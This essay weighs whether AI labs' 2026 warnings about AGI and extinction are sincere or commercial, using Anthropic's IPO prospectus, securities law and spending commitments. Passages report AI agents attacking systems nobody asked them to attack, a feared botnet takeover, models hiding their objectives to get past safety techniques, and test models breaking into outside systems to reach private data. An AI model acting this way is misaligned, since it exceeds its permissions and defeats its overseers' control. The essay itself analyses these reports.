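Brockman ended his briefing on GPT-6 Astra with the words "Welcome to the AGI era" (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). He left users to decide whether Astra itself qualified as AGI. Journalists disagreed about what OpenAI had claimed. Franzen wrote in *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (2026) that the company thought Astra likely marked the onset of AGI, which its charter defines in terms of economically valuable work. Horne wrote in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, and one founder thinks AGI is here* (2026) that OpenAI wasn't officially calling Astra AGI and that Brockman was speaking for himself. Because Brockman gave a personal opinion, OpenAI got the headlines without making an official claim that it would have to defend.

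Altman seems to have been less keen on the term. *OpenAI Declares the AGI Era* (Hermes, 2026) reports that he had called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" on a podcast a few days earlier. The post is a weak source because a bot's account published it, but the remark resembles what Altman told CNBC in 2025.

Amodei prefers the term "powerful AI". In a January essay he argued that it could be two years away, Semafor reported. That would be early 2028, within the range he gave the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025 and about a year later than the date on Anthropic's website.

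Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), was more urgent and gave two reasons for slowing down. First, AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors (recursive self-improvement). Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

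He proposed that labs give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis also endorsed the essay, according to *The men building AI want us to fear it* (Samrat X and Sharma, 2026).

On 30 November, Altman and Brockman proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). A lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. They suggested measuring progress by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model chooses among when predicting text. They also said they would rather never build superintelligence than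 surrender human control.

Amodei's warning also implies a timeline. He wrote that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. That extra time would hardly matter to someone who thought those levels were fifty years away.

### Danger as a sales pitch

Alexander describes three versions of the charge that the labs' warnings serve their business. In the advertising version, customers conclude that AI smart enough to kill everyone must be smart enough to do their paperwork. In the distraction version, newspapers that cover extinction have less room to cover plagiarism and water use. In the regulatory capture version, which he calls the most popular, governments decide that only a few large, well-connected companies can be trusted with AI, and ban everyone else.

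The claim that danger warnings serve as advertising has some support in the way Amodei writes. Quartz said his January essay read partly as a "positioning statement" and counted 12 uses of his phrase "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He meant the phrase as a warning about concentrated power, but it could also work as advertising. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, observed that AI's enormous risk, combined with its potential, is in some ways Anthropic's main selling point, because the company courts business customers by emphasising safety.

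Regulatory capture makes commercial sense too, because many compliance costs are the same for small and large companies. Suppose a safety law costs every lab $10 million a year. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, so at that rate the law would take about 0.015% of its annual revenue, compared with half the revenue of a start-up that brings in $20 million a year.

The danger can be real despite these motives. Samrat X and Sharma propose adding a fourth camp to the debate's usual three, for people who think both that the heads of the labs may be trying to fool everyone and that AI may kill everyone. Similarly, a lab can profit from saying that powerful AI is close even if the claim is true.

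### Alexander's three arguments

Alexander considers all three versions clearly false. He first argues that experts without ties to a large AI company are just as concerned as those with them. Over half of the researchers in the AI Impacts survey saw at least a 10% chance of extinction or a comparable disaster. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. If Amodei were inflating his estimate to impress customers, one would expect it to be far above ordinary researchers' estimates, but the two overlap.

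"Just as concerned" still overstates the evidence, because nobody has asked a representative sample of lab staff the same question. Outsiders' opinions also aren't fully independent, since AI researchers read what lab leaders write. But the survey makes it hard to argue that the labs made up the danger.

It is much weaker evidence about when AGI will arrive. Alexander cites Paul Christiano, who left OpenAI in 2021 and founded a non-profit, as putting the odds of disaster at 50/50 soon after AI reaches the human level. Christiano could give that answer whether he expected such systems next year or next century. If we ignore disasters caused by weaker AI, the connection is:

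P(disaster by 2036) = P(AGI by 2036) × P(disaster by 2036 if AGI arrives by then)

Two researchers can disagree sharply about when AGI will arrive and still give about the same probability of disaster. One might put the chance of AGI by 2036 at 20% and the chance of disaster if it arrives at 50%, for an overall risk of 10%. Another might put those chances at 90% and 11%, which also gives about 10%.

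A warning that gives a date and a probability does imply a minimum chance that the AI it describes will exist by then. The State of AI, a small news site, quotes Evan Hubinger of Anthropic as writing that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and putting the chance above 10% within the decade. He must therefore think there is also a more than 10% chance that AI capable of this will exist by then. That forecast is modest, since the average researcher in the 2023 survey gave a 10% chance that machines would be able to do every task by 2027.

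Alexander's second argument is that the heads of the labs gave these warnings before they had companies. This is a good reply to the idea that they invented the danger to sell shares. Altman's blog post of February 2015 supports Alexander's argument, although what Amodei said in 2013 was milder than Alexander suggests.

Critics became suspicious because the labs grew much more alarmed in 2026, a change that the labs' old warnings can't explain. Amodei explains the change by saying that slowing down used to be pointless. He wrote that studying the models of 2023 to make later ones safe would have been like trying to learn human psychology from experiments on bacteria, whereas researchers can learn a great deal from the current models.

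Anthropic was losing ground when he wrote this, and a company that has fallen behind gains from a slower race, so his motive could have been commercial. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reports that Anthropic struggled relative to OpenAI in the third quarter, when customers disliked several of its models and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. But Altman also supported the idea of a slowdown, even though OpenAI had just released Astra. A leader and a struggling rival are unlikely to have had the same commercial reason to want one, although Altman gave up nothing by saying that he agreed.

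Alexander's third argument is that if these plots were real, they would be "incredibly dumb". Warnings about extinction have drawbacks, and an executive who only wanted to raise the share price could find an advertisement with fewer of them. Less than two weeks after Anthropic published its prospectus, potential investors doubted that it could list its shares in November as planned, according to Reuters' *AI backlash could threaten Anthropic IPO timing, potential investors say* (2026). Anthropic also warned in the prospectus that its public statements about the risks of AI "may be used against us in litigation" (quoted in Chakravorti, *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, 2026).

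This is the weakest of the three arguments. It works against the claim that the warnings are advertising, because frightening the public is a roundabout way to sell software. It doesn't work against the claim that they are an attempt at regulatory capture, which can be a clever strategy for a company that can afford to comply with the rules. Companies also do foolish things, so a plan's foolishness is only mild evidence that nobody followed it.

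### Do the labs act as if they meant it?

Other critics accept that the labs may believe in the danger but complain that they don't act accordingly. *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* (Stan, 2026) describes two weeks in early summer when both labs published warnings that AI was outrunning regulation. During the same period, both released their most powerful models yet, offered free tools to attract developers, and filed draft IPO papers. Anthropic announced its draft on 1 June.

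One way to judge the autumn's proposals is to ask who has to act before they cost the proposer anything.

| Proposal | Who has to act | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators with employee-like access | Each lab can do it alone | Anthropic has begun working with them |
| Limits on pace in democracies | Other labs and governments | Proposed |
| Agreement with authoritarian governments | Governments | Proposed, though the US and China have set up a hotline for AI incidents |
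| Limits on how far AI may exceed human ability | All leading labs | Proposed |

Only the first has required much sacrifice from anyone so far. Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic will let the evaluators in but will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does too.

The labs have made some sacrifices. Fried reported that OpenAI slowed the release of Astra to add safety tests after finding that the model might be able to break into well-protected systems. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) claimed that Anthropic had often given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission. The best-documented example is its dispute with the US government. Nolan reports that Anthropic refused to allow all lawful government uses of its models, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February, President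 Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using the models, and the Department of War labelled the company a national security risk.

The dispute over autonomous weapons shows that Anthropic will lose business over a stated principle, which makes its other statements somewhat more credible. But a company can object to such weapons without expecting AGI, so the dispute is weak evidence about Anthropic's timelines.

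### What the law does to a prospectus

Before a company sells shares to the American public, it must file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The prospectus is the main part of it. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought the shares can sue if the statement misstated an important fact or left out one that readers needed to avoid being misled. They don't have to prove the company meant to deceive them. The company's directors, the officers who signed the statement and the banks that sold the shares are liable too, unless they can show they investigated with reasonable care. Someone who deliberately lies in a registration statement can also go to prison.

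Forecasts normally get more protection. Since 1995, the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act has given listed companies a "safe harbour" against private lawsuits over a forecast if it came with meaningful warnings about what could go wrong, or if the people suing can't prove that whoever made it knew it was false. Congress excluded initial public offerings (IPOs), in which a company first sells shares to the public. IPO buyers have no history of public accounts and past forecasts to check the company against, so they depend more on what it tells them.

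Anthropic therefore had less protection for a forecast in its prospectus than it would have for the same forecast a year later. It still had some, because judges had developed their own rule that clear and specific warnings can protect a company from liability for a forecast, and they rarely punish vague optimism.

In a 2015 case about Omnicare, a supplier of medicines to nursing homes, the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement of fact merely because it turns out to be wrong. A company can be liable if it didn't hold the opinion, or if it left out facts about the basis for it that would have changed how a reasonable investor understood it. A court hearing a case about an AGI prediction would therefore have to consider whether the company believed the prediction separately from whether it was accurate, and could order the company to hand over its emails.

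The State of AI made the same point before Anthropic filed. It argued that for five years the company had been able to discuss existential risk with unusually few consequences, and that officers and directors would now have to sign their names to what the company said about it.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic made its prospectus public on 26 October 2026. In a letter to prospective shareholders, the founders wrote, "To build AI is to harness cognition itself". They said they had founded the company in large part to help the world gain the benefits of AI and avoid its dangers.

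Ortutay counted 93 pages of risk factors, the things that could hurt an investment, in Anthropic's 335-page prospectus. Anthropic warned that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people misused it or gave it a high degree of autonomy. According to Nolan, Anthropic acknowledged that this concern exists even inside the company. It also told investors that a disaster could cause more harm than the whole insurance industry could cover.

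Other passages concern research done by AI. According to Nolan, Anthropic wrote that its models produce much of its code and "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research". If those models were misaligned, pursuing aims their developers didn't intend, they could undermine that work or introduce weaknesses into the next generation of models. Their capabilities might also improve faster than the company could develop safety measures. The models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives.

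Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, adds that four of the company's models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. One found a password, gained administrator access and reached a person's private information. Anthropic said it had no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks.

Different parts of a prospectus deserve different amounts of trust, because the law treats them differently:

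| Kind of statement | Example | Legal danger if it is wrong | Value as evidence of belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past fact | Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September | High | High, but only about the present |
| General optimism | AI harnesses "cognition itself" | Very low | Low |
| Warning | AI could pose existential risks | Very low | Low |
| Spending commitment | Hundreds of billions of dollars for computing | High, and Anthropic may owe the money even if sales fall | High, but about future sales more than AGI |

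### Why 93 pages of risks prove little

The law encourages companies to list risks, because investors sue over dangers a company left out and hardly ever over dangers it mentioned that never came about. Jay Ritter, a finance professor who studies IPOs, told CBS News that companies going public commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*).

Anthropic also had its own legal reason to mention extinction in its prospectus. Its chief executive had published an estimate of the probability, and in September a departing researcher and one who stayed had said publicly that AI might kill everyone. If Anthropic had left the risk out, it would have had trouble explaining the omission in court, whatever its directors privately believed. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) already discussed that month how the lawyers might word the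 disclosure.

The warning is weak evidence of sincerity. Suppose 95% of companies whose leaders sincerely feared extinction would list it as a risk, and so would 80% of companies whose leaders had only talked about it for effect. By Bayes' rule, a reader who began with a 50% estimate that the leaders were sincere would raise it only to 54%. These numbers are illustrative, but the warning would be strong evidence only if the 80% figure were much lower.

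Comparing the lengths of risk sections helps only a little, because length is evidently a poor measure of how strongly a founder believes in AGI. SpaceX, which owns Musk's AI lab, went public in June with a prospectus of more than 250 pages, 38 of them risk factors. That is at most 15%, compared with 28% of Anthropic's prospectus. Musk has been predicting superhuman AI since at least 2020 and said that Amodei was right about slowing down, yet SpaceX's list is less than half as long as Anthropic's. Mills counts 69,800 words of risk factors from Anthropic, 50,400 from Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers, and 15,600 from Meta. Quantinuum's total suggests that lawyers write a great deal about any unfamiliar technology.

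Anthropic also framed the dangers as threats to its business. In one passage Ortutay quotes, the company warned that capabilities could advance faster than safety measures, which would make safety incidents and regulation more likely and "could adversely affect our business". Chakravorti complains that Anthropic counted only what AI might cost its shareholders. He found one mention of people's overreliance on AI and none of the loss of skills. This only slightly supports the distraction version of the marketing charge, because the company did discuss lost jobs and the land, water and power that data centres use.

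### Spending commitments

Anthropic's promises to pay for computing power are better evidence of what it believes. Mills puts them at $750 billion and Mowshowitz at roughly $800 billion. Some of the agreements require minimum payments regardless of demand, while customers can cut their spending relatively quickly. If Anthropic fails to meet certain obligations, it could trigger defaults on others and lose access to the computing power it needs.

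At the rate of the third quarter, the company's revenue would be about $67 billion a year, so it has promised to spend more than 11 years' worth of its current revenue. How fast that revenue has to grow depends on the length of the contracts:

| If the payments run for | Yearly cost of $750 billion | Compared with revenue at the third-quarter rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | $150 billion | 2.2 times |
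| 10 years | $75 billion | 1.1 times |

Managers who privately thought AI was a bubble would not sign such contracts, unless they expected to sell their own shares before it burst. The commitments could ruin the company, and the founders have much of their wealth in it. But most of the money at risk belongs to other people. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it on hand.

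The spending commitments are strong evidence that Anthropic expects a very large business, but weaker evidence that it expects a machine able to do everything a person can. Anthropic's revenue rose by 45% in the third quarter, which Mowshowitz called disappointing. Two more quarters of that growth would multiply revenue by about 2.1, almost enough to cover the five-year schedule, though not the company's other costs. A manager with no opinion about AGI could sign the same contracts by projecting recent sales growth forward.

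### A warning that plays the danger down

Journalists mostly found the prospectus extreme. Mills called its risk factors the wildest in the history of IPOs. Mowshowitz, who has long argued that AI could kill everyone, thinks by contrast that Anthropic played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. In his view, the prospectus mentioned existential risk only briefly and treated controlling AI as a fairly ordinary problem. He thinks the company wanted credit for a grand mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal business.

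Both views can be right, because the warnings are extraordinary compared with those of other companies but milder than what Anthropic's own staff have said. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within the decade at more than one in ten, while the warnings that reporters quoted from the prospectus include no probability.

If Mowshowitz is right, this counts against the claim that the labs' warnings are advertising. A company that believed fear of AI attracted investors would have emphasised the danger in its prospectus. Anthropic and its bankers apparently judged that investors would rather hear about a growing software business. The tone of the prospectus also fits the claim by Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned in September, that lab leaders sound more sensible in public than in private. But lawyers describe almost everything in a prospectus as a possible cost to the business,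 which makes any danger sound smaller. The tone may owe as much to them as to any judgement about what investors want.

Mowshowitz reads "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, as Anthropic's core business plan. He reports that the company says it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. In September Amodei had written that this process must be pursued "very carefully, if at all". In November he proposed a law with speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

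So Anthropic told investors that its success depended on AI self-improvement, which its chief executive wanted the law to restrict. The two positions are compatible, since a company may need some self-improvement to keep up and still want a legal limit that also binds its rivals. Even so, this is the clearest case in 2026 of a lab changing its emphasis with its audience. An investor who read only the prospectus and a voter who read only the essays would form quite different ideas of what Anthropic was trying to do.

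The plan is also some of the best evidence that Anthropic's short timelines are sincere. The company's directors signed a document in which its future depends on AI doing much of AI research. If they didn't expect that, a court could find that they had stated an opinion they didn't hold. They could have described a business that sold better chatbots each year, which would have been easier to defend.

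### The sale, and OpenAI's missing prospectus

On 10 November, Anthropic began presenting the offering to investors and announced an expected price of $70 to $78 a share (Anthropic, 2026). Barmann (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Is Pressing on With Thursday IPO, Despite a Spooked Market* that it was a bad time to sell shares in an AI company, but Anthropic sold them at $83. On 19 November the shares opened at $111.50, briefly valuing the company at more than $2 trillion (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*), and closed at just over $97 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*).

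Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its IPO, breaking the $75 billion record SpaceX set in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. Evidently the 93 pages of risks in the prospectus did not put investors off. That doesn't show that the warnings attracted them, because they could also see revenue growing by 45% in a quarter.

OpenAI has not yet faced the same test. Barmann reports that it filed its draft confidentially and has delayed its offering, probably until 2027. Mowshowitz notes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that OpenAI also wants to pace the frontier. But OpenAI made that proposal, and Brockman announced the AGI era, without the liability that comes with a prospectus. When OpenAI publishes its prospectus, its lawyers will have to decide whether to tell investors that it has already built AGI.
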